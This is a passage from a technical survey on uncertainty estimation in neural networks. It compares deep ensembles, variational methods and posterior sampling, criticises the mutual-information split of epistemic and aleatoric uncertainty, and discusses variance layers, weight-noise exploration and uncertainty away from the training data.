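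Their theorem doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it assumes that the data identify a single best setting of the weights and that training finds it. Under those conditions, every seed would lead to the same network, as happens with logistic regression, and the ensemble's disagreement would be zero however little data there was. Real networks have a large seed part, so they don't meet the conditions, and the theorem can't establish that their two parts add up to the Bayesian quantity. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

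The readings also lead to different advice. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting data, since averaging removes the variation between seeds. On the Bayesian reading, the members disagree because several solutions fit the data. More members give a better estimate of the uncertainty but do not reduce it.

### Ensembles against single posteriors

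By the time Fort and colleagues wrote, deep ensembles had been more accurate and better calibrated than approximate Bayesian networks in several benchmarks, particularly on shifted data. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison easier to interpret by expressing a method's test performance as the number of separately trained networks that would match it. In that study, many sophisticated methods performed only as well as a few networks. *Variance Networks* shares three of its four authors with this study.

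Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage over methods that fit one Gaussian, but has also found samplers that improve on ensembles. Kobialka and colleagues compared four methods on regression tasks, using a network with about 700 weights and three different splits of each data set:

- **Laplace approximation.** They trained one network and fitted a Gaussian around the weights of its last layer.
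- **Mean-field variational inference.** They maximized the ELBO with the Adam optimizer and predicted from 100 draws.
- **Deep ensemble.** They trained ten networks, stopping each when its results on validation data no longer improved.
- **Posterior sampling.** They started a separate sampling run from each trained network and kept 1,000 weight settings per run.

The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) and the average log density of the true outcomes (higher is better).

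| Data set and measure | Laplace | Mean-field | Ensemble | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil, error | 0.237 | 0.276 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Bike sharing, error | 0.252 | 0.318 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| Concrete, error | 0.482 | 0.350 | 0.297 | 0.270 |
| Energy, error | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Airfoil, log density | −1.06 | −0.98 | −0.29 | 0.02 |
| Bike sharing, log density | −1.05 | −0.99 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
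| Concrete, log density | −1.13 | −1.00 | −0.51 | 0.04 |
| Energy, log density | −1.05 | −0.95 | 1.56 | 1.95 |

Sampling had the lowest error on three data sets, and the mean-field fit had a higher error than the ensemble on all four. The log densities exaggerate the gap. The Laplace and mean-field log densities barely change between data sets, although the errors do. They almost exactly match the values for predictions with a constant standard deviation of about 1.1 for Laplace and 1.0 for mean-field, far larger than the errors. If the mean-field predictions for the airfoil data had a standard deviation equal to their typical error, their log density would have been about −0.13, better than the ensemble's. The two methods' scores probably depend more on how they set the noise in the outcome than on how well they represented uncertainty about the weights.

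The image test avoids this problem, since a classifier needs no separate noise setting. Kobialka and colleagues trained a small ResNet with 76,106 weights on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | Mean log probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 78.5% | −1.67 | 12.9 |
| Mean-field | 71.3% | −0.84 | 15.8 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 82.2% | −0.53 | 11.6 |
| Sampling, 10 runs | 82.7% | −0.51 | 14.4 |

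This comparison uses one Gaussian but ten networks, so it can't separate the quality of the posterior from the benefit of several starting points. The mean-field fit also did unusually badly. A ResNet-20 trained with IVON reached 92.7% on the same data, which suggests that the small network or the older fitting procedure partly caused the poor result.

When Kobialka and colleagues compared 1,000 sampling runs with 1,000 separately trained networks, the advantage of sampling depended on the task. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, sampling reached 87.15% accuracy and the ensemble 87.06%, a difference of nine images if the test set has the usual 10,000. On the bike sharing data, using a network with four hidden layers instead of three, sampling had an error of 0.226 and the ensemble 0.251, although the ensemble had been slightly ahead in the comparison with ten members.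 Sampling took about a quarter longer than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but 8 and 12 times as long per member on two small tabular data sets.

In the most recent comparison, Hülskamp and colleagues tested ensembles against IVON, a stronger variational method, for their networks that predict missing labels in tables. The ensembles had eight members, or four for the largest network. The table shows the relative improvement in mean log probability across 30 data sets, both for an ensemble compared with its average member and for 64 IVON draws compared with IVON's mean weights.

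| Weights | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10% | 2.48% | 2.65% | −0.24% |
| 2 million | 2.89% | 0.65% | 2.56% | −0.04% |
| 7.5 million | 2.67% | 0.44% | 2.82% | −0.14% |
| 9 million | 1.69% | 0.18% | 1.81% | −0.06% |

The ensemble's advantage persisted with 10,000 rows, but IVON's did not. Starting a sampling run from each ensemble member improved the result by at most another 0.42%. These gains required several training runs instead of one.

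As Hülskamp and colleagues increased the number of synthetic training tables, the error due to limited training data fell roughly in inverse proportion, but the share of predictions on which two small networks disagreed levelled off at 7.6%. They also trained an ensemble of eight full-size networks with 27.5 million weights, each for 27.5% of the steps used for the official model. The ensemble's rating on a public benchmark was 1552, within the confidence interval of the official model's 1575. Training the eight networks in parallel took 37% as long as the official run but used 2.2 times as many steps in total.

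### A population from one pretrained model

Training even a few copies of a large language model is usually too expensive. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, instead draw a population from one trained model by adding noise to its normalization layers. If $x$ is the input to such a layer, its output becomes

$$y = \mathrm{Norm}(x) + z, \qquad z \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

The trained weights stay fixed and contain everything the model has learned. Yang and Zhang set $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by hand, so no further training is needed, and setting both to zero recovers the original model. They draw $z$ once per response, so the same member of the population generates every word. Storing the noise takes less than a megabyte, whereas they estimate that storing fixed dropout masks for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 14 gigabytes.

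Keeping one noise draw fixed for the whole answer gave 46.4% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, while drawing new noise of the same size ($\sigma = 0.02$) at every word gave 40.2%.

On a large multiple-choice test, Yang and Zhang took $K$ answers to each question and counted it as solved if any answer was right. The noisy population did about as well as ordinary random sampling of words at $K = 1$, and increasingly better as $K$ grew. They take this as evidence that the noise leads to different valid lines of reasoning. But more varied guessing could also raise this score, and the test doesn't show how a user would pick out the right answer. On open-ended questions, the population's answers also differed more in meaning.

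They then used the population in reinforcement learning, where 16 attempts at each question supplied the training signal. This is the purpose for which Venkatkrishna and colleagues used IVON's fitted noise. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose for all four models:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Noisy population |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.7% | 64.9% |
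| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 34.0% | 37.4% |

Every model improved on every test, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but some individual gains are small. On a 500-question test, Qwen3-8B went from 60.6% to 61.4%, a difference of four questions. Yang and Zhang trained on only 400 examples and did not search widely for the best settings.

These experiments measured the variety and correctness of generated answers, but did not test whether disagreement within the population gives calibrated probabilities. Yang and Zhang call their method Bayesian-inspired and do not claim to sample from the exact posterior. They set one $\sigma$ by hand for all layers, partly because learning the variances from a small data set could overfit and damage the model's general competence.

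## What disagreement between draws measures

An averaged prediction of 0.5 for "cat" can occur because every draw of the weights gave 0.5, or because half of the draws put nearly all the probability on "cat" and the other half on "dog". The usual way to distinguish these cases is to split the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes are equally likely. If $p^{(s)}$ is the prediction of draw $s$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $S$ draws, then

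$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\!\left(p^{(s)}\right) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(s)} \,\|\, \bar p\right).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the single draws stands for the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it stands for the epistemic part. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Depeweg and colleagues with formalizing this split in 2018 and Smith and Gal with popularizing it in the same year. Here are three pairs of draws for a two-class problem, in nats:

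| Draws | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The pairs in the top two rows have the same averaged prediction. In the top row, finding out which network is right would lower the uncertainty about the label from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. In the middle row, it would not lower the uncertainty, because both networks give each label a probability of 0.5. (The sum of the parts in the top row differs from the total by 0.01 because of rounding.)

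### When mutual information falls as data accumulate

Calling the mutual information epistemic assumes that the spread of the draws represents what the data leave undetermined. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard view that epistemic uncertainty is a property of the posterior and grows as the posterior becomes less concentrated. More data can remove this uncertainty only if the posterior narrows as data arrive.

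Jain and Bates worked out how fast the mutual information then falls. For $n$ training examples it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for the input and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of the predicted probability under the posterior. Doubling the data halves the mutual information. For a model that only estimates how often a coin lands heads, $\sigma_k^2$ is $p(1-p)$ for both outcomes and the sum is 1. The mutual information is then about 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 1,000, however biased the coin is.

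For the theorem to hold, some setting of the weights must give the true probabilities, and the data must be able to distinguish it from all others. The predictions must change smoothly with the weights, the prior density must be positive around the true setting, and the predicted probabilities must not have extreme outliers under the posterior. The formula holds only for large $n$.

Neural networks fail the condition on distinguishing weights, if only because swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged. This alone is fairly harmless because mutual information compares predictions, so differences between weight settings that compute the same function add nothing to it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites work by Rügamer in which uncertainty about the parameters persists even though the data have fully determined the function.

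A posterior that doesn't narrow as data accumulate is a more serious problem. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating the whole data set does not change the distribution of predictions under dropout. A thousand copies of the data would cut the coin model's mutual information to about a thousandth of its value but would not change a dropout network's. The paper describes the lemma as somewhat contrived. It applies when the dropout rate is fixed independently of the data, not when the rate is trained.

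Different methods can therefore give very different values for the same network. Jain and Bates estimated the mutual information of a LeNet-5 on MNIST separately with dropout and with influence functions, which approximate how the trained weights would change if the training examples had different importance. The estimates were correlated, but those from influence functions were about ten times smaller. Jain and Bates suspect that influence functions miss the randomness of training because they start from a single trained network. Another explanation would be that dropout adds noise that has little to do with missing data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that mutual information from dropout fell in a narrow range. That may be good enough for ranking inputs, but the thesis used a richer posterior because its work required meaningful absolute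 values.

The same caution applies to IVON when the effective sample size $\lambda$ is a tuned setting. Each weight's variance is inversely proportional to $\lambda$, and for small noise the mutual information is roughly proportional to the weight variances. Dividing $\lambda$ by ten would then multiply the mutual information by about ten on the same data.

### The noise of a variance layer is part of its code

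With a fitted prior, training a variance layer is maximum likelihood, so its variances are the ones that fit the data best and do not measure what the data left undetermined. Duplicating the data set doubles the expected log-likelihood but does not change the best variances, provided that the other layers have no penalty that becomes relatively weaker with more data. As in the dropout lemma, repeating the data therefore does not make the weights less random, even though training sets the variances of a variance layer.

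The two-pixel example shows what this does to the mutual information. A unit's activation has standard deviation 3 for class A and 0.3 for class B. Suppose that these widths are exactly right and that the later layers compute the exact probability of each class from the activations. The network then has nothing left to learn about these images. For an image of class A, the split is nevertheless as follows:

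| Units | Averaged probability of A | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The label is certain given the pixels, so the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should both be zero, but with one unit both are positive. The 0.31 nats come from draws in which the wide Gaussian produces a small activation, and more images would not remove them as long as the widths stayed the same. Adding seven more units removes them, even though every weight keeps the same variance. Neklyudov and colleagues describe repeated units as a kind of ensembling inside the network, which is a fair description of this effect.

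High weight variance can therefore accompany low predictive uncertainty, and vice versa. In an ordinary posterior, a weight with high variance is usually one that the data do not determine precisely. In the variance layer, the weight with standard deviation 3 identifies class A, while a weight with a standard deviation near zero can be pruned.

LeNet-5 trained on MNIST shows the same separation. With one zero-mean layer, the data term of the ELBO was −4.0 over 60,000 training images, so a single draw had an average loss of only 0.00007 nats per image. This limits how much probability the averaged prediction can give to wrong digits, so the total uncertainty on the training images averages less than 0.001 nats. The mutual information can't be larger than the total, so the draws agree almost perfectly on these images, even though the sign of every weight in the layer is random.

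On test images the draws agree less often. An MNIST network whose means the KL term had driven to zero reached 98.2% accuracy with one draw and 99.3% with 20. Some of that disagreement may come from images that more training data would settle, and some may be noise from the code. Neklyudov and colleagues reported accuracies, not mutual information, so the share due to each is unknown.

Training several variance networks separately could help distinguish epistemic uncertainty from noise in the code. The mutual information over all their draws is exactly the average disagreement within each network plus the disagreement between the networks' averaged predictions. Jain and Bates use the same identity to separate the effect of the random seed from that of the data. Noise from the code falls in the within-network part, so the between-network part is the better candidate for epistemic uncertainty.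 If two one-unit networks both give class A an averaged probability of 0.84, the mutual information is 0.31 nats, all of it within the networks. No published experiment has tested this proposal on variance networks.

### Criticisms of the decomposition

Critics also question the split for networks whose posteriors do narrow. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures how much the draws diverge rather than how little the model has learned. If a model considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible for "cat", its mutual information is 0.19 nats. If half of another model's draws give 0 and half give 1, the value is 0.69 nats. The second model has narrowed the possibilities to two extremes, yet its mutual information is more than three times that of the first, which has ruled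 out nothing.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the faults of mutual information and adds that its value changes when all the draws shift by the same amount. Two draws with predicted probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.005 nats, while 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.014. Jain and Bates regard this as reasonable, because if the outcome is nearly certain and the predictions still vary, more data should be able to remove the variation.

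The same list includes the claim that mutual information need not grow when the draws spread further around an unchanged average. Under the standard definition of such a spread, mutual information cannot fall. Entropy is concave, so spreading the draws cannot raise their average entropy, while the total entropy stays the same.

A common replacement is the label-wise split, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops in response to the criticism by Wimmer and colleagues. It treats each class as a yes-or-no question and uses variances instead of entropies:

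$$\bar p\,(1 - \bar p) = \mathbb{E}\left[p\,(1-p)\right] + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

For draws of 0.9 and 0.1, the total of 0.25 splits into an aleatoric part of 0.09 and an epistemic part of 0.16. The epistemic part no longer depends on where the draws lie, because 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as 0.85 and 0.95. *An Isotropic Approach* presents this split as avoiding all the listed faults, but the one about ignorance remains. The variance is 0.08 when every probability is equally plausible and 0.25 when the draws are 0 and 1. No measure that grows whenever the draws move apart can be highest when the probabilities are evenly spread.

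Mutual information is also blind to errors that all draws share. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) writes the average divergence of the draws from a reference distribution $\mathring q$, such as the true class probabilities, as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \mathring q)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar q)\right]}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, \mathring q)}_{\text{systematic gap}}.$$

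If every draw gives (0.9, 0.1) and the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is zero and the systematic gap is 0.37 nats. The gap can't be computed from the draws alone because it depends on the true probabilities.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that mutual information is inconsistent with the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that data can reduce. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weight attached to it keeps its prior variance however many such images are added, so the draws still disagree about a new image in which the pixel is bright. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one could collect, and the formula for mutual information doesn't take that into account.

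With only $S$ draws, the estimated mutual information can't exceed $\ln S$, so ten networks can reach at most 2.3 nats on ImageNet, although its thousand classes allow up to 6.9. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) analyses which values are possible for a given number of draws and classes. The estimate is also too low on average. If each draw is equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), two draws agree half the time and give an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is 0.18 nats instead of 0.37. For small disagreements, the estimate is too low by a fraction of about $1/S$, or 5% with 20 draws.

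Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, discuss two remedies. One averages the KL divergence over all pairs of different draws. In the example, this gives 1.76 nats when the two draws differ and 0 when they agree, and the average of 0.88 is the same for any number of draws. Gillis and colleagues mainly object that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of draws. Twenty draws need 380 comparisons of short lists of probabilities, which take far less time than running a large network 20 times. The objection therefore matters mostly for large ensembles of small last layers.

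Gillis and colleagues' own method uses only the mean $\bar p$ and standard deviation $s$ of each class probability across the draws. It gives each class a reliability weight of $1 - e^{-\bar p/(ks)}$, where $k$ is an adjustable constant. With $k = 1$, draws of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reliability of 0.59, while two draws of 0.5 give a reliability of 1. A related score compares the gap between the two most probable classes with how much that gap varies across draws. They report results competitive with the pairwise method.

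Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models, and sometimes also when there is little training data. Theory predicts the opposite in both cases. The two-pixel example may partly explain the collapse in large models, since adding units cut the mutual information from 0.31 nats to almost nothing without adding any data. This is a conjecture, because Fellaji and Pennerath did not study variance layers and the causes may differ in ordinary networks.

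### Choosing a measure for a task

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a family of ways to split total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, one for each way of scoring predictions. The total is the expected loss of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if the true probabilities were known, and the epistemic part is the difference. The log loss gives the entropy split. The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, gives the label-wise variances summed over the classes. The zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, gives an epistemic part that is zero whenever all draws favour the same class.

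| Draws | Log loss | Brier score | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0 |

These are only the epistemic parts. In the bottom row, the draws give different probabilities but the same answer, so the zero-one measure does not reflect their disagreement.

Hofman and colleagues found that the best uncertainty measure depends on the task. Mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For active learning, in which an algorithm selects examples for people to label next, the epistemic measure from the zero-one loss consistently did better than the others, probably because a label is most useful where it could change an answer. When a model may decline to answer doubtful cases, the right score is the total uncertainty, computed with the same loss used to evaluate the answers. Total uncertainty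 is appropriate here because ambiguity and ignorance both lead to mistakes.

These results probably also depend on the data. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which estimators of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance when outcomes were substantially random. Most image benchmarks have nearly unambiguous labels, so success on them is weak evidence that an estimator works on more random data.

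For a variance network, declining to answer is the safest of the three uses because it doesn't require deciding which part of the uncertainty is epistemic. Active learning is riskier because an algorithm that selects for high mutual information could keep requesting labels for images whose code is noisy, and those labels would not reduce the noise. Both points are inferences from the formulas, not experimental results.

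### Exploration with weight noise

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, so it has to try actions that it doesn't yet favour. Using random weights is one way to vary its actions. If the program draws its weights once and keeps them for a whole attempt, it behaves consistently within that attempt and differently in the next. This works as long as the draws behave differently in useful ways, even if their disagreement doesn't measure ignorance.

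Neklyudov and colleagues tried variance layers for this purpose on two small control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm). The policy, the network that chooses the actions, had three layers with 256 units in each hidden layer, and the second hidden layer was a variance layer. They compared it with a policy with fixed weights and with one that added trainable noise around informative means, drawing new noise for each attempt.

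Across nine random seeds, the variance policy learned more slowly on average but tended to reach a better final score. Neklyudov and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is a fair description given that they tested only two easy tasks. They suggest that more noise may improve exploration if the network can still represent a good policy. The slow start would fit this, since a variance layer has no informative means to rely on before it learns useful variances.

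An agent that treats its noise as a measure of ignorance should explore less as it learns. *Randomized Prior Functions* criticizes dropout on this ground, since an agent that relies on it can't distinguish an outcome seen once from one seen a thousand times. By the duplication argument, a variance layer trained on a fixed data set has the same defect. In reinforcement learning, training can still shrink the effect of the noise where the noise lowers the reward, but this reduction depends on the reward rather than on the amount of evidence.

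Language-model training in 2026 uses much smaller noise around informative means. Venkatkrishna and colleagues worked with a method in which a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all 16 fail, or all succeed, it learns nothing from that problem. Sampling words at a higher temperature makes unlikely words more probable without changing their order, whereas noise in the weights can change which word is most likely. In the best variant, four draws of the weights each produced four of the attempts. For Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

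| Weight noise | Initial standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.0% |
| IVON, $\lambda = 10^{10}$ | 0.0003 | 41.4% |
| IVON, $\lambda = 10^{9}$ | 0.001 | 44.0% |
| IVON, $\lambda = 10^{8}$ | 0.003 | 0% (training collapsed) |
| Same size for every weight | matched to IVON | 42.1% |

The noise helped only within a narrow range, and the best setting differed between models, with a $\lambda$ of $10^{10}$ working better for Qwen2.5-Math. Because there were only about 17,000 training problems, a $\lambda$ of $10^9$ is a setting for exploration, not an estimate of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

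The learned differences between weights seem to matter, since noise of equal size for every weight did worse than no noise, but most of these results come from single training runs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used three seeds to compare the best variant with training without noise. The best variant scored higher on every seed, by 0.9 points on average. Starting from the curvature estimates of an earlier supervised stage did not clearly help, and fewer than 8% of those estimates had moved more than 10% from their common starting value. On programming problems, the score rose from 13.8% to 15.2%.

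They also tested the variant closest to exploration by posterior sampling, in which each attempt uses a fresh draw of the weights and always picks the most likely next word. Training was unstable, and even the most stable run did much worse than the variant that combined four draws with ordinary random sampling of words.

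## How weight uncertainty behaves away from the training data

One reason to give weights a distribution is the hope that draws will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. For independent weights, the activation of unit $j$ has variance

$$\sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_{ij}^2.$$

This formula contains the input and the weight variances but no term for the distance between the input and the training data. The variance can be large only if the input is large or if it activates noisy weights.

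### Brighter images and quiet directions

In the two-pixel example, each unit has weights with standard deviations 3 and 0.3. Class A images are (1, 0) and class B images are (0, 1). Now add a background pixel, which is sometimes lit in both classes. It doesn't help to tell them apart, so suppose that training has shrunk the standard deviation of its weights to 0.05. With eight units, the best rule chooses A if the average squared activation exceeds 0.42:

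| Input | Standard deviation of activation | Draws classified as A |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (1, 0, 0) | 3 | over 99.9% |
| Class A, twice as bright (2, 0, 0) | 6 | over 99.9% |
| Class B (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | under 0.1% |
| Class B, twice as bright (0, 2, 0) | 0.6 | 32% |
| Class B, ten times as bright (0, 10, 0) | 3 | over 99.9% |
| Background only (0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | under 0.1% |

Doubling the brightness of a class-B image makes the draws disagree, but only because the new activation width, 0.6, happens to lie near the boundary between the two known widths. This disagreement is not a reliable warning, because at ten times the brightness the activations have the same distribution as those of a class-A image, and the draws agree on the wrong class.

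An image that lights only the background pixel belongs to neither class, but its activations are close to zero, so the rule assigns it to B. If the later layers compute exact probabilities for the two classes, the odds in favour of B are typically about 90 million to one, compared with about 2 million to one for a real class-B image. The network is therefore more confident about the unfamiliar image. A complementary code copes better with changes in brightness but doesn't fix this, because two units with activations near zero look like the class for which both units are narrow.

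Ordinary posteriors have a related problem. Doubling the input doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of each first-layer activation, so the noise doesn't grow relative to the signal. In a ReLU network without biases, it also doubles every logit in every draw of the weights, so each draw keeps its predicted class and becomes more confident. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67, which rises to 0.87 if the input doubles and to 0.99995 if it grows tenfold. Far from the data, the averaged prediction therefore approaches the fraction of draws that favour each class. If seven of ten draws favour one class and three favour another, it approaches 0.7 and 0.3, and if all ten favour the same class, it approaches certainty. Biases only delay this, because they become negligible when the input is large enough.

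In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), all the fully connected ReLU networks trained on a two-dimensional problem with two classes gave extreme probabilities for unfamiliar inputs. Their uncertainty stayed low or zero however many training points they had. Two Bayesian models without a fixed set of weights, a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, gave probabilities around 0.5 for these inputs.

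### Between two groups of training data

Unfamiliar inputs can also lie between groups of familiar ones. If a network learns a curve from measurements near $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, its draws should agree at both ends and spread apart in the middle. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this in-between uncertainty. They proved that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and independent Gaussian weights can't represent it in some simple cases. If the straight line between two inputs $p$ and $q$ passes through the origin, then for any point $r$ on the line that is closer to the origin than both ends,

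$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at inputs −1 and 1, its standard deviation at 0 can be at most 0.14. A similar bound holds on lines that cross a plane $x_d = 0$ at a right angle. Both bounds apply to every distribution of this form, so a better optimizer or a different prior can't avoid them.

Much of the proof follows from the activation formula. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden outputs $h_i(x)$, so for fixed first-layer weights its variance is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 h_i(x)^2$ plus the variance of the bias. Each $h_i(x)^2$ is zero on one side of a threshold and a parabola on the other, so it is convex, and so is a sum of such terms with positive coefficients. The variance therefore can't peak between two points where it is low. Random first-layer weights add another term, which Foong and colleagues showed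 is also restricted, though less strictly.

Correlated weights don't have this limitation. Consider

$$f(x) = b + w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where $b$ is a standard normal bias and both weights always equal $-b$. Then $f(x) = b\,(1 - |x|)$, which has standard deviation 0 at −1 and 1, and standard deviation 1 at 0. If the three numbers are independent, their variances add up instead, and the output is least uncertain at 0.

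The bound also covers variance layers, since zero-mean Gaussians are a special case. For networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian dropout, including on the inputs, Foong and colleagues proved that the variance at the origin can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points surrounding it.

Exact inference does produce in-between uncertainty. Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points. Sampling from the exact posterior gave a much larger variance between the clusters than at them, and so did the exactly solvable limit of infinite width, a Gaussian process. The variance of the mean-field fit was as small between the clusters as at them. The theorem depends on where the origin is. For example, it gives no bound at 2 for data at 1 and 3. However, Foong and colleagues found that mean-field fits behaved similarly on lines between randomly chosen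 points.

### What depth allows and what training finds

The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that independent Gaussian weights can then approximate any continuous mean function $g(x)$ and any continuous variance function $h(x)$ over a bounded region, if the network is wide enough. Their construction ends in two units. The first outputs $g(x)$, shifted to be non-negative, and is multiplied by a weight that is nearly fixed at 1. The second outputs $\sqrt{h(x)}$ and is multiplied by a weight with mean 0 and variance 1, which adds $h(x)$ to the variance without changing the mean.

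All the uncertainty in this construction comes from one variance-only weight, but the nearly fixed layers before it determine where the uncertainty is high. For it to be high where data are missing, those layers must compute a function that is large there. The likelihood doesn't favor such a function, because it depends only on the outputs at the training points.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, extended the result from means and variances to the whole predictive distribution. They argue that depth removes the need for complicated posteriors. Suppose a network without non-linearities computes $w_3(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ with independent weights. Its two slopes, $w_3w_1$ and $w_3w_2$, share the factor $w_3$, so their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(w_3)\,\mu_1\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of $w_1$ and $w_2$. The network therefore behaves like a shallower one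 with correlated weights. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ belong to a variance layer, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are zero, so the covariance is zero. The covariance remains if only $w_3$ has zero mean.

Farquhar and colleagues also sampled the exact posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights. The loss from ignoring correlations between weights was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth. For a DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, accuracy was 78.6% with or without correlations, but the calibration error was 2.0% with them and 4.6% without. These tests used data similar to the training data, so they don't show how uncertain deep mean-field networks are away from it. Farquhar and colleagues also state that their proof doesn't show that variational training will find the posteriors it describes.

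Foong and colleagues tested this on their two clusters. The mean-field standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers didn't help. When they started training from a deep network that already had suitable uncertainty between the clusters, maximizing the ELBO removed it. The training objective is therefore at least partly responsible, as it is in the wide networks of Coker and colleagues, where the posterior with the best ELBO doesn't depend on the data.

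*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* reports that mean-field training did produce substantial in-between uncertainty in a regression using a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, though less than sampling did. Foong and colleagues scaled their priors differently from Farquhar and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Missing in-between uncertainty can do practical harm in active learning. Foong and colleagues used a data set about ship propulsion with 14 inputs, in which most of the variation lies along one direction. Each method started with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example with the largest predicted variance. The table shows the error on test data, where always predicting the mean would give about 1:

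| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen examples | Gaussian process, random examples | Mean-field, chosen examples | Mean-field, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network never selected examples from the clusters closest to the centre of the data. Its choices were worse than random with fewer than four hidden layers and no better than random with four.

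### Inputs that never varied in training

An exact posterior can have the opposite problem, with so much uncertainty in some directions that its predictions become much worse. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared accurate posterior sampling with ordinary training of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. On normal test images, averaging predictions over the posterior samples was more than five percentage points more accurate. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it reached only 44% accuracy, against 69% for the ordinary network.

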